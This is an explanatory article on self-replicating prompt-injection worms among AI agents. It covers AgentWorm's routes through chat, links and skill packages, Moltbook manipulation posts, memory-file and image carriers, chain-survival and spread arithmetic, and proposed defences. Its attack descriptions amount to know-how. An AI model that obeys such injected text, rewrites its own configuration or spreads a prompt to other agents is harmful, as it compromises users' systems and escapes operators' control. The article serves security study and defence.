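The AgentWorm prompt adds a rule to its host agent's configuration that makes the agent include the prompt whenever it replies or shows the result of an action in a shared channel. Every agent in the channel can then receive the prompt, including those that join later, so the host doesn't have to pick a target. In a sample conversation published by Zhang and colleagues, a newly infected agent passed the prompt to a newcomer less than two minutes after receiving it.

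The simplest of AgentWorm's three routes, pasting the instructions directly into the chat, succeeded in 55% of 750 trials.

| Model | Success rate of pasted instructions |
|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.39 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.31 |

Pasting the instructions directly worked better than either of the other routes on Minimax-M2.5, where the target wrote them into its configuration in every trial. On the other four models, pasting did no better than sending a link. An attacker gains little from pasting on a cautious model, but it requires no web page or package that somebody could take down.

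The rates are for whole conversations, not single messages. An infected agent could spend up to 24 turns persuading one target and correcting its edited file. The extra turns make the infection more likely to succeed but also more visible to people in the channel.

In a real channel, a member who noticed the messages could warn the target's owner, and an administrator could remove the infected agent. But if the target accepts the first message, they may have only a minute or two to act before the target begins sending the prompt itself. The experiment included no people who could intervene this way, and the agents saw no unrelated conversation. Zhang and colleagues expect the prompt to spread more slowly and less reliably in real channels, where other messages would compete for the agent's attention and some platforms would shorten or block long posts.

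### What happened on Moltbook?

A public forum for agents offers the widest audience. Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit on which AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) recounts that some observers called it a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. The obvious fear for security researchers was that a post could get agents to repost it and so spread through the site without further help.

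The security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, covering roughly the first seventeen days. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classifies 18.28% of them as harmful. Most of these were manipulative in tone, a category the company says may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts (3,378) were classified as malicious, meaning that they contained things like scams, attempts to steal passwords or harmful commands. A security specialist checked the malicious posts by hand.

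Some posts tried to control the agents reading them by imitating system messages, so that the agents would upvote, follow or repost. A request to repost acts as a replication instruction. A request to upvote can help an attacker without any copying, because a higher-ranked post reaches more agents, but it is still a single post that a moderator can delete.

Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, ran the largest campaign of this kind. 10a Labs believes one person controlled both. On 31 January, they published 1,884 posts containing hidden instructions to upvote and follow, 1,018 of them within one minute. They also posted a slogan 5,295 times. A simple script probably posted these messages directly, although a self-copying prompt would also produce many nearly identical posts.

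People could post through agents' accounts, so repeated text on Moltbook is weak evidence that a language model repeated it. The site soon added a test to keep people out, but 10a Labs notes that people could pass it by hand or with a language model's help. To establish a hop, a researcher would have to show that an agent read the post and published a copy because of it.

10a Labs counted the hostile posts that agents could have encountered, but did not try to measure how many agents obeyed them. Many posts probably had few readers, since only 5,161 of the 228,684 posts, or about 2%, received more than 50 comments. The company warns that hostile instructions could spread from agent to agent and affect large numbers of them, but this is a forecast based on what the agents can do.

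There is also some evidence of resistance. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined how agents responded to posts containing instructions. Such posts were common, but the risky ones were more likely than the rest to attract replies that warned against them or appealed to rules. A critical reply may put off other agents if it appears in their context windows along with the post. The replies don't show whether agents followed the instructions, because an agent can do so without commenting, and the study had no records of the agents' actions outside the forum.

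## How do memory files, tool outputs, web pages and images carry the prompt?

A chat message usually leaves an agent's context window when the session ends. If the agent has saved the text in a file, the software can load it into context again weeks later, even if someone has deleted the original message. Files, web pages and images can also carry the prompt to new agents, often without any model writing it out again.

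### How a file brings the prompt back

Zha and Wang describe a sequence in which outside text enters a persistent carrier, the software later loads the text into the context window, and the model then acts on it. Their attack used the task lists of agents that run on a heartbeat, which means the software wakes the agent at regular intervals and loads its task list so that the model can decide whether anything needs doing.

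The attacker posts a message in a channel the agent reads, and the model writes the instructions, or a reworded version of them, into its task list. They stay there until the next heartbeat, when the software loads the list and the model follows them along with its real tasks. If the agent normally posts updates in a shared channel, it posts the prompt there too, and other agents can save it in their own lists. The attack worked in all three open-source agent programs that Zha and Wang tested, with no human involvement after the first message, but they don't report how often it failed.

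The delay between the write and the read makes the attack harder to catch. A filter that checks each conversation separately would have to recognise the danger either in a request to edit a task list or in the agent's routine reading of its own notes. The delay also slows the attack, because an agent that wakes once an hour may take up to an hour to pass the prompt on.

AgentWorm makes two entries in OpenClaw's configuration file. The entry in the list of startup steps runs the payload, and the entry in the rules for group chats makes the agent send the prompt to others. Because the entries are separate, a host can spread the prompt even when the payload fails.

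OpenClaw also loads the agent's saved memories and descriptions of installed skills. Zhang and colleagues rank these below the configuration files in authority, but the software doesn't enforce any ranking. An agent can give a sentence from a skill the highest authority by copying it into its configuration.

### Is reading more dangerous than writing?

Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading can be more dangerous than writing. Computer security usually treats reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as a threat to integrity. Someone who can read a payroll file learns salaries, while someone who can write to it can change them. With an agent, the attacker's text does nothing in storage, but it can change what the model decides to do once it enters the context window.

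This risk depends on how the file is read. In an "exposed" read, a model or another program that makes decisions receives the file's contents or a free-form summary of them, which may repeat the instructions. In an "opaque" read, a program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code. For example, if a spam filter returns only yes or no, the instructions in an email can't reach Ana's assistant through it.

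The Biba model, a set of security rules from the 1970s, already barred trusted programs from reading less trusted data. But whether it is better to control reading or writing depends on the file. If the software loads a file at every start, anything written to that file will later be read, as Zha and Wang acknowledge. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped AgentWorm by blocking the write. It therefore makes sense to control writing to configuration files, which seldom need to change, and reading from mailboxes and documents, which have to accept outside text.

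RTW-A, the defence that Zha and Wang propose, makes roughly this division. The software locks configuration files while the agent is running. It marks any other file as tainted if its text came from outside, or from a model that had already read outside text. It does not load a tainted file into a model that can still take high-risk actions, such as running commands or messaging other agents. New long-term memories go into a separate store. The software accepts only those that come from an allowed source, expire after a set time and fit a fixed format, which excludes free-form instructions about future behaviour.

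Zha and Wang prove that no prompt can complete the write, read and action sequence under these rules, which directly forbid the necessary steps. The proof assumes that the software checks every exposed read and every high-risk action, which is the hard part in practice. In tests on one of the three programs, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they have not published its effect on speed.

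Few OpenClaw owners seem to use the sandbox they already have. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. Of the 82 files they could analyse, 51 controlled who could connect to the agent, but none turned on the sandbox. Controlling connections doesn't help against AgentWorm, which arrives through conversations the agent has already accepted. People who publish their configuration may be less careful than other users, so the share of all users who turn on the sandbox could be higher. One drawback of the sandbox is that it discards the agent's changes, including useful ones, at the end of each session.

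### Where the software puts the text

Zha and Wang wrote a program that analyses an agent's source code to find files that could carry a prompt. It looks for every path from where the software reads a file to where it assembles the model's input. They found 31 carriers in three agent programs: 11 in the first, 12 in the second and 8 in the third. The agents could write to all of these carriers with their normal permissions. Zha and Wang did not name the programs because the developers were still working on fixes.

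The software loaded 26 of the carriers into the user prompt and 5 into the system prompt. The system prompt comes at the start of the context window and holds the operator's standing instructions, followed later by the user prompt with the current request. Task lists typically go into the user prompt, while descriptions of the agent's identity and policies go into the system prompt.

Zha and Wang report that models obeyed the attacker's text more often when it was in the user prompt than when it was in the system prompt. They attribute this to models treating the user prompt as a direct command and to its position immediately before the model's answer. In their table, however, they rate compliance only as "High" for the user prompt and "Lower" for the system prompt, and they leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper.

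The two groups also contain different kinds of file, so position may not be the cause. A model might be more likely to act on a to-do list than on a description of its personality, wherever the software puts them. A fair test would place the same text in both positions. Developers also train many models to give the system prompt priority over the user prompt, which should have the opposite effect.

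Models can still comply at high rates with malicious instructions in the system prompt. AgentWorm's instructions are in a file that OpenClaw loads into the system prompt, and Minimax-M2.5 ran the payload in 89% of trials. Moving every file into the system prompt would therefore give an owner little protection from this attack.

### Private and shared memory

A file that only one agent reads keeps that agent infected but doesn't infect other agents. Zha and Wang showed this by changing the permissions in one of the agent programs. With messaging turned off, the prompt stayed on the host but did not spread. With file writing turned off, an agent could still pass the prompt on during a session but did not stay infected. Preventing both outcomes required turning off both messaging and file writing, which leaves an agent of little use.

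The result for messaging holds only if no other agent reads the infected file. If several agents share a file and one writes the prompt to it, the prompt enters the others' context windows when they read the file, without any message being sent. The file then both stores the prompt and acts as its transmission channel. If Ana's whole department used one mail database, one email from an attacker could reach every assistant that searched the database.

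In OpenClaw, each agent has its own SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality and values. Hermes Agent keeps one such file for the whole machine, so a change to it affects every session there. Zhang and colleagues point out this risk but did not measure it. They tested Hermes with skill packages, and their OpenClaw agents shared no files.

Shared memory also makes an infection harder to remove. If an owner cleans one agent's private notes but not the shared file, the agent picks up the prompt again the next time it reads that file. The owner has to find and clean the shared file too, but any agent that has already copied the prompt into its private notes can write it back.

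A code repository, which stores a software project's shared files, can carry a prompt between people who have never exchanged a message. When a coding agent changes a file and uploads it, every agent that later downloads the project may read the new text. AgentHopper, one of the AI worms that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, spread this way. The Word attack on Microsoft Copilot described earlier is similar, since the prompt copies itself into documents that other people's assistants may later open.

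People usually have a chance to stop a prompt from spreading through a repository, because many projects require someone to review a change before it is merged into the shared version. But reviewers mostly look for faults in the code and may pay less attention to instructions in a documentation file. If an agent can approve its own changes, no person has to review them.

### Web pages and other tool outputs

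To read a web page, a model writes a request that names a tool and an address. The agent's software then fetches the page, converts it to text and adds the text to the context window. Search results, documents and command output enter the same way. Whoever controls the page therefore controls part of the model's input, even though the agent requested the page.

On AgentWorm's web route, the infected agent posts a link to a page that looks like a setup template. The target has to fetch it and then write the page's instructions into the configuration file. This succeeded in 51% of 750 trials. The table compares this route with the skill route, in which the infected agent recommends an add-on package.

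| Model | Web link | Skill package |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| All models | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Fetching the page is an extra step at which the attack can fail. On Minimax-M2.5, instructions pasted into the chat always reached the configuration file, but instructions behind a link did so in only 89% of trials. The payload then ran in 74%, so on this model more attacks failed after the instructions reached the file than before.

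Agents can't avoid reading outside text, so the rule against loading tainted files doesn't help with web pages. Zha and Wang would let the agent read a page but then withdraw its high-risk abilities until someone clears the context window or a separate check approves the text. The agent could still summarise the page, but it couldn't edit its configuration or write to other agents without permission.

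This defence should stop AgentWorm, but it would be hard to use in practice. Zha and Wang count messages from other agents as outside text and sending messages to other agents as a high-risk action, so an agent in a group chat would need permission for nearly every reply. They say the defence didn't disrupt ordinary work, but they don't describe a test in which agents had to hold a normal conversation with each other.

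Zhang and colleagues tested the same three warnings against pasted instructions and web links. With web links, the attack's success rate was 0.54 without a warning, 0.45 with either of the two milder warnings, and 0.25 with the strictest. The drop to 0.45 could easily be chance in groups of 20 trials.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't establish whether Hermes Agent resists the web route. The program refuses to open addresses on the local machine or a private network, and they ran all their tests on a private network, so they left out the web route. This rule would not block a page on the public internet.

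### Skill packages and copying by reference

OpenClaw's marketplace automatically scans skills for malware but requires no human review. The AgentWorm skill contains setup instructions that make the agent add the prompt to its configuration file.

The skill route worked better than a web link on every model, and the difference was largest on GLM-5. One likely reason is that setup instructions are normal in a package but unusual in a chat message, so a model is less likely to reject them. The success rate was 0.81 without any warning, 0.65 with the weakest of the three warnings, 0.75 with the middle one and still 0.50 with the strictest. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the rise between the weakest and middle warnings, but it amounts to two more successes in 20 trials and could be due to chance.

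The rate of 0.82 may be higher than it would be in real use. Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the experiment that a script set up. If the package was already on the target's machine, the test skipped a step at which a real agent might have declined to install it or the marketplace might have removed it.

The attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, using packages rewritten to pass its scanner. The comparable rate on OpenClaw, with the same model, was 91%. The rate on Hermes was lower partly because it loads a package's full text only on demand, so a package can stay installed for a long time before the model reads the harmful part.

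Links and packages copy the prompt by reference, so each new host downloads the original text. Mistakes that one host makes when writing the instructions into its own configuration file usually don't reach the next host.

The attacker also keeps control of the original. A change to the page or package reaches every agent that fetches it afterwards, so agents infected at different times may hold different versions of the prompt, and today's page may not match what an infected agent read last week. But all the infections on these routes lead back to one address or package, which gives investigators a starting point.

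### Images that steer the model

An image can carry a prompt without containing any readable words. Models that accept images convert them into numbers with a component called a vision encoder. Small changes to the pixels alter these numbers and can push the model towards an output the attacker has chosen, while the picture looks the same to a person. Software can attach the image file to a new message unchanged, so the model does not have to reproduce the prompt, as it would with text. The model's output only has to make the software send the image on.

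The first version of the Morris II paper, which Cohen and colleagues released in March 2024, included an attack of this kind on an email assistant. The assistant used LLaVA, an openly available model that reads text and images, to sort each incoming message as spam, something to answer, or something to forward. The mail program acted on the model's decision automatically, so the user did not have to request a draft or press send.

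The test email was a real advertisement from the drone maker DJI. LLaVA classified the original as spam, so it would not have been forwarded. Cohen and colleagues then adjusted the attached picture step by step, using the model's own calculations to find small pixel changes that would make the desired answer more likely. With the altered picture, LLaVA classified the same advertisement as a message to forward. The advertisement was the payload, since the aim was to spread spam.

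Unlike in the text version of the attack, the mail program makes the copy. The image changes the model's decision, and the program then forwards the email with its attachment. The model outputs only a short classification and a list of recipients, so a detector like the Virtual Donkey, which looks for long passages repeated from the input, would find nothing. Cohen and colleagues suggest preventing replication in this version by rephrasing everything the model writes, but that would leave the attachment unchanged.

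It also spreads sooner than the text version, because the sorting assistant examines every email on arrival and can forward the image immediately.

The attacker doesn't choose the recipients. The assistant showed LLaVA eight earlier emails and asked which correspondents might be interested in the advertisement. In 80 runs, LLaVA chose each of the first three correspondents less than 34% of the time and each of the last five more than 50% of the time. The order of the emails therefore affected who received the advertisement, even though the order was unrelated to the correspondents' interests.

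Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often the image spread, arguing that they didn't need to because a decision to forward guarantees that the email goes out. But the next assistant must also decide to forward it, and its input may differ slightly, for example because the subject line has changed. They adjusted the image for one email and one set of instructions, so its success with later assistants is an assumption.

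A separate test used ten pictures of worms, each adjusted to make the model output exactly the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens of a passage about computer worms. The success rate fell as the text got longer. A short command to forward an email is therefore a much easier target than a full written prompt, and an attacker using an image needs only that command.

### Agent Smith

A month earlier, Gu and colleagues had studied what happens when such an image enters a large population of agents. Each simulated agent had a record of recent conversations and an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asked a question and the other answered. The questioner's model wrote a short plan for the conversation, and the software searched the questioner's album for the image that best matched the plan. The software then showed this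 image to both agents and saved it, unchanged, in the answerer's album.

The attacker's image had to match almost any plan, make the questioner ask a harmful question, and make the answerer give a harmful answer. Gu and colleagues adjusted it using 512 recorded conversations, changing either a narrow border or every pixel by a very small amount. They needed full access to both the language model and the search model, just as Cohen and colleagues needed full access to LLaVA.

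The image started in the album of one agent out of 256. With a border 6 pixels wide, 23% of the agents had produced the harmful text by round 8, 94% by round 16 and nearly all by round 24. These figures come from the simpler of two kinds of conversation, and the image spread slightly more slowly in the more varied kind.

Gu and colleagues describe this growth with an equation. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, *β* the chance that a questioner passes it to an answerer without it, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

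$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The product *c*(1 − *c*) is the chance that a questioner has the image and its partner does not. It is divided by 2 because only half of the agents answer in each round. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, which is 75% when *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1. If *β* is 2*γ* or less, the image eventually disappears, so a defence can work either by making transmission rarer or by clearing infected albums faster.

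In the simulation, an agent loses the image when newer ones push it out of the album, so agents with smaller albums recover faster. With the 6-pixel border and the more varied conversations, 78% of agents were producing harmful text in round 16 when albums held ten images, compared with 54% when they held two. But albums of six images gave a higher rate than albums of ten, 88%, probably because a larger album contains more harmless pictures that may match the plan better.

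In the best-known result, almost all of a million agents were infected in 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes infection from a single agent, but Gu and colleagues started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, or about 17 if counted round by round. The conclusion that the number of rounds grows slowly with the population still holds.

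The simulation also made transmission easy. The questioner had to show its partner an image in every round, and the software saved it automatically. The language model never decided whether to send anything, so the image only had to rank first in the search. When Gu and colleagues used smaller changes to the image, some attacks failed because the agents seldom produced the exact harmful text, even though the image continued to spread. Some agents wrote something close to it, which the test did not count.

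### Would an image still work today?

Both experiments used models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail, but the basic weakness remains. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a method that attacks only the vision encoder, which is more efficient than working through the whole model. In its example, a slightly altered picture makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. A worm is harder to achieve, because a wrong description doesn't make an agent forward the picture. The attacker would need to get a particular response from the model, and get it again from each new host.

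Another obstacle is that many services resize or compress pictures before passing them on. Gu and colleagues tested random resizing, mirroring and JPEG compression. The attack still reached about 90% of the agents, but only after the researchers had designed the image to withstand these changes and allowed larger alterations to it. When half of the agents ran on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, an image made for both models infected nearly all the agents. It is less clear how well the attack would work on a model whose internal workings the attacker can't examine.

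Writing the instructions on an image in plain words is simpler and may have become more practical. Gu and colleagues tried this and infected no agents, but they used LLaVA-1.5, a small model, and they cite an earlier demonstration in which GPT-4V followed text in a picture. Current models generally read such text much better. People could see the instructions, but an attacker would not need any access to the model, and the instructions would survive compression as long as the words stayed legible.

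Agents that operate a computer through screenshots can take in an attacker's image just by taking a screenshot. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide the altered pixels in a small part of the screen, such as an app's icon. The screenshot is a tool output, like a fetched web page. To spread further, the image would still have to reach another agent's screen, for instance because the first agent posted it or sent it as a file.

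## How likely is the prompt to survive many hops?

A prompt survives many hops only if every host does what the first one did, so even a small chance of failure at each hop adds up. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 35% of chains get through ten hops. Real chains are harder to predict because the steps within a hop depend on each other and the text may change along the way.

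### The steps of a single hop

For the prompt to get from Ana's mailbox to Ben's, the search has to find the attacker's email, the model has to copy the prompt, and Ana has to send the draft. The probability of all three is

$$P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{copied} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{sent} \mid \text{found and copied}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each later factor covers only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying overall success rates gives the wrong answer when successes tend to occur together. Suppose the search finds the attacker's email for a quarter of Ana's drafts, and the model copies the prompt whenever the search finds the email. The overall copying rate is also 25%, because the model can't copy a prompt from an email the search didn't find. Both steps succeed in 25% of drafts, but multiplying the two overall rates gives about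 6%.

Multiplying the success rates of each stage is also misleading for the AgentWorm results. With Kimi-K2.5, the prompt reached the configuration file in 65% of trials, the payload ran in 48%, and the agent passed the prompt on in 55%. Multiplying these rates gives 17%, but all three stages succeeded in 40% of trials.

| Model | Three rates multiplied | Measured success in all three |
|---|---|---|
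| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The chance that a prompt passes all three stages is the product of their conditional rates. Zhang and colleagues tested the payload only after the prompt had reached the file, which happened in 65% of trials on Kimi-K2.5. The payload ran in 74% of those trials, and the agent passed the prompt on in 83% of the trials in which the payload ran. Multiplying the three rates gives 40%. Successes also cluster because each model's figures pool easy and difficult routes, and a trial on an easy route is likely to pass every stage.

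Cohen and colleagues describe their combined success rate for Morris II as the product of the rates for retrieval, copying and payload. This is correct if they multiplied each draft's scores of 0 or 1 before averaging, or if each later rate was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but not if they multiplied three overall rates. Their result of about 20% suggests that they avoided this mistake. Multiplying three overall rates could give 20% only if the search had found the attacker's email at least 58% of the time, which is unlikely when it returned 20 of about 100 emails.

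### Twenty hops of Morris II

In the Morris II chains, the infected email was always in the context window, so the results leave out cases where a search fails to retrieve it. Up to the eleventh hop, more than 90% of drafts contained both an exact copy of the prompt and private data, whether the window held 10 emails or 100. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth hop, depending on the number of emails.

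A constant risk of failure per hop doesn't fit all of these results. Falling to 90% over eleven hops means losing about 1% of the surviving chains at each hop, which would leave 83% after twenty. The best result at twenty hops, 80%, is close to this, and with only 50 chains in each test the difference could be chance. The worst result was 40%, and falling from 90% to 40% in nine hops would require almost 9% of the surviving chains to fail at each hop.

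Cohen and colleagues attribute the later decline to the model's nondeterminism. Random sampling can explain why one chain fails while another succeeds, but sampling alone should not make the twelfth hop riskier than the second. None of their experiments varied the temperature, so they didn't test this explanation.

Differences between mailboxes don't explain the decline either. The order of the employees was random, so later hosts were no harder to infect on average. If some chains were weaker from the start, they would tend to fail early, and the loss rate would fall over time.

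Something probably changed along the chain, and it may have been the text around the prompt. Each new host receives an email that includes the previous assistant's reply and its list of private details, and this extra text may eventually make copying harder. The prompt's own wording can't have changed gradually, since the test counts the first altered character as a failure, but the test doesn't score the surrounding text. Checking this explanation would require comparing the drafts from early and late hops.

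The model made a large difference. With ten emails in the window, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the twentieth hop, a loss of about 2% per hop if the rate was constant. These older models' results may not apply to current ones, but they show that a prompt can pass through twenty hosts with almost no loss.

### AgentWorm's shorter chains

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 chains on each of AgentWorm's three routes and stopped them after five hops at most. They report a mean chain length and a success rate per hop for each route. If every hop succeeds with the same probability *p* and the chain ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful hops is

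$$p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5.$$

Counting the hop that fails as part of the chain gives a higher number, $1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4$.

| Route | Success per hop | Reported mean length | Expected successful hops | Expected attempted hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 0.86 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Skill package | 0.96 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Pasted instructions | 0.74 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

For pasted instructions, a constant success rate predicts 2.2 successful hops rather than the reported 3.0. The rate may have started high and fallen along the chain, which would let more chains get through the early hops. Or the reported length may include the failed hop. That would match the figure for pasted instructions exactly, and the differences on the other two routes are small enough to be chance.

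The second explanation also fits the arithmetic better. If 30 chains had completed 90 hops in total, and each had ended after at most one failure, the success rate per hop would have been at least 0.75 (90 successes in at most 120 attempts). The reported rate of 0.74 is slightly too low for that, unless Zhang and colleagues calculated the average in some other way.

Mean length therefore can't establish whether the success rate fell. Single-hop trials on Minimax-M2.5, the default model in these experiments, are more informative. In those trials, the newly infected agent passed the prompt on in 87% of cases with a web link, 97% with a skill and 99% with pasted instructions. In the chains, the rate per hop was almost as high for links (86%) and skills (96%), but much lower for pasted instructions (74%). If the first pasted hop succeeded 99% of the time and all later ones had the same lower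 rate, that rate would be about 63%.

This comparison assumes that the chains also ran on Minimax-M2.5 and that a hop counted as successful even if the payload failed. The second assumption is reasonable because otherwise the web route must have worked much better in chains (0.86) than in single trials (0.66).

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in wording. As models rewrote the pasted instructions, a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion", and the instructions for editing the configuration file became vaguer. The next agent then had less reason to comply and less precise text to copy.

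The word-by-word check in the attack can't reverse these changes. An infected agent compares the target's file with its own copy, so once a host has weakened the wording, it will "correct" the next host's file to match. Links and packages avoid this problem because they copy by reference.

### How repeated rewriting changes a text

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied similar changes in ordinary texts using a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one person to the next. They passed texts through 100 steps on Gemini 3.0 Flash at a temperature of 1. At each step, the model received only the previous output and a request to pass on its important parts. They ran every chain 100 times.

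One text was a 195-word news article with 26 facts and phrases to track. An average of 8.8 survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. About 17 of the 26 items had gone by step 20, whereas a constant loss rate would have removed about 5 by then. After that, the text changed little. Loss slowed in these chains, whereas in most of the Morris II tests it sped up.

Survival also depended on the type of information. The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually survived. Half of the claims and hedged statements disappeared after one step. A link or package name might survive as reliably as the city's name, but the article contained neither.

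In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to extremely assertive. All ten drifted towards the same moderate tone. The three most assertive versions lost an average of 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Something similar happened to AgentWorm's authoritative wording.

But rewriting can also make a text sound more like instructions. When a balanced discussion of data privacy was rewritten, it gained lists and more directive language, such as advice on what to prioritise. The share of directive language rose from 1.1% to 3.1%. An attacker's steps might therefore survive as a list even after the claim of authority has disappeared.

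The researchers told the model in these chains to select the important parts of texts that contained no instruction to copy them. In an infection, the host follows the self-propagating prompt and tries to reproduce all of it. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when the prompt passes through an agent that doesn't obey it, such as one that summarises a channel's messages for other agents.

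*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that biases too small to notice in one output can build up over repeated transmission and make different texts converge. A one-hop test could therefore miss a change that matters after ten hops.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. After 100 rounds through Thai, a report about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on a bend had become one about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it. Texts translated through French changed much less. Temperature also affects how far a text drifts.

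They then repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures, using an 8-billion-parameter model. At temperatures near zero, the articles lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. At a temperature of 1, the articles lost the most accuracy and kept changing. This makes sense because once a model without random sampling returns a text unchanged, it will normally keep doing so, whereas sampling can introduce a new error in any round.

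There is some evidence that random sampling increases drift, but that doesn't explain why Morris II's losses sped up after the eleventh hop. A low temperature might also let a self-propagating prompt settle into a stable wording, though that wording might no longer work, depending on what the prompt had lost by then.

Mohamed and colleagues also asked models to rephrase texts without translating them, and the wording changed fastest when three different models took turns. A prompt might therefore drift faster when it moves between agents running on different models than in a test where every agent uses the same model. Stricter instructions to preserve the text reduced errors in their translation chains, and a replication instruction might have a similar effect.

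Zha and Wang point out that a summary can weaken a prompt's authority, remove details of what to do, or drop the replication instruction. They developed an automated search for wording that survives summarising and paraphrasing, and report a chain of three hops between different agent programs. They give no success rate for longer chains, but their work suggests that these changes are less of an obstacle to an attacker who designs the text to withstand them.

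### When does the spread sustain itself?

A chain test gives each host only one successor, but a real host may have many chances to infect others. At a success rate of 0.2 per email, a prompt would almost never survive twenty hops if each host sent only one email. A host that sends ten emails has an 89% chance of infecting at least one recipient, assuming that the emails succeed or fail independently and every recipient uses a vulnerable assistant.

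The average number of new hosts that one host infects is called the reproduction number, *R*. If each host has *k* uninfected contacts and infects each with probability *p*, then

$$R = kp.$$

The number of new hosts tends to grow from one generation to the next if *R* is above 1, and the spread eventually dies out if *R* is below 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition as needing more than 1/*p* contacts. In their multi-hop test, they followed a single chain because the number of agents to simulate would otherwise have grown exponentially. They also cleared each agent's context after a session, so an idea could persist only in files.

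The model behind this threshold is a branching process, which treats each host as the start of a separate branch and assumes that the branches don't affect one another. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that write reusable skills for themselves, states the further assumptions that every infected skill has the same chance of producing new ones in every round and that the infection still has plenty of room to spread. The study also removes the attacker's original entries, because otherwise new infections from the attacker could make a dying spread look self-sustaining. Even then, five rounds may be too few to tell whether the infection will last.

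The number of contacts can matter more than the success rate. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that making each hop ten times less likely to succeed doesn't slow the spread if each host reaches ten times as many agents. For StockAgent, a trading system with a forum that every agent reads, the paper's model predicts that the spread can pass the threshold once there are more than ten agents, even with the most resistant language model tested. Injections succeeded against that language model at a rate of roughly 0.1 per contact. However, this rate doesn't measure whether the infected agent then passes on a copy, which a worm also needs in order to spread.

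### A worked example with email

Suppose Ana sends assistant-written emails to five people with the same kind of assistant before anyone removes the attacker's email from her mailbox. If each email has the 20% success rate of the Morris II experiment, *R* is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The spread is exactly at the threshold and will eventually die out, because some generation will by chance produce no new hosts.

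With ten emails to ten people, *R* is 2. But who receives the emails also matters. If only four in ten recipients have a vulnerable assistant, *R* falls to 0.8. If all ten emails go to just three people, as four, three and three emails, Ana can infect at most three. The expected number is

$$(1-0.8^4) + 2(1-0.8^3) \approx 1.57.$$

If only four in ten of these people have the assistant, the number is 0.63. The calculation overestimates the worm's spread because it treats repeated emails to the same person as independent chances. Emails to one person are often about the same subject, so if the search misses the attacker's email once, it will probably miss it again.

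The experiment doesn't show whether Morris II would pass the threshold in real use, because it measured success per draft but not how many different people a user writes to, how many of them use the same assistant, or how long an infected email stays in a mailbox.

### Why an average of two may still lead to nothing

An average of two new hosts doesn't mean that every host infects two others. Some infect none, and the spread can end by chance while there are only a few hosts. Let *q* be the probability that a spread starting from one host eventually dies out. This happens only if the spread from each of its new hosts also dies out, so

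$$q = P(0) + P(1)q + P(2)q^2 + P(3)q^3 + \cdots,$$

where *P*(*n*) is the probability that a host infects exactly *n* others. The answer is the smallest value of *q* between 0 and 1 that satisfies the equation.

If the number of new hosts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model when a host has many contacts and a small chance of infecting each, the equation becomes $q = e^{R(q-1)}$. For *R* = 2, the solution is about 0.20. The first host infects no others in 13.5% of cases, and the spread dies out in a later generation in another 6.8%.

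The answer changes if infections are spread less evenly between hosts. In every row of the table, a host infects two others on average.

| How new infections vary | Chance that the spread dies out |
|---|---|
| Five contacts, each with a 40% chance | 11% |
| Ten contacts, each with a 20% chance | 16% |
| Poisson distribution | 20% |
| Very uneven (negative binomial, dispersion 0.5) | 64% |

The last row describes superspreading, in which most hosts infect few or no others and a few infect many. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) observed this pattern in a simulated population of agents. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents, mostly through a single shared item. The dispersion of 0.5 in the table is only an example, but it shows why an average from a few outbreaks can mislead. Many attempts would fail early, while those that reached a superspreader could grow very quickly.

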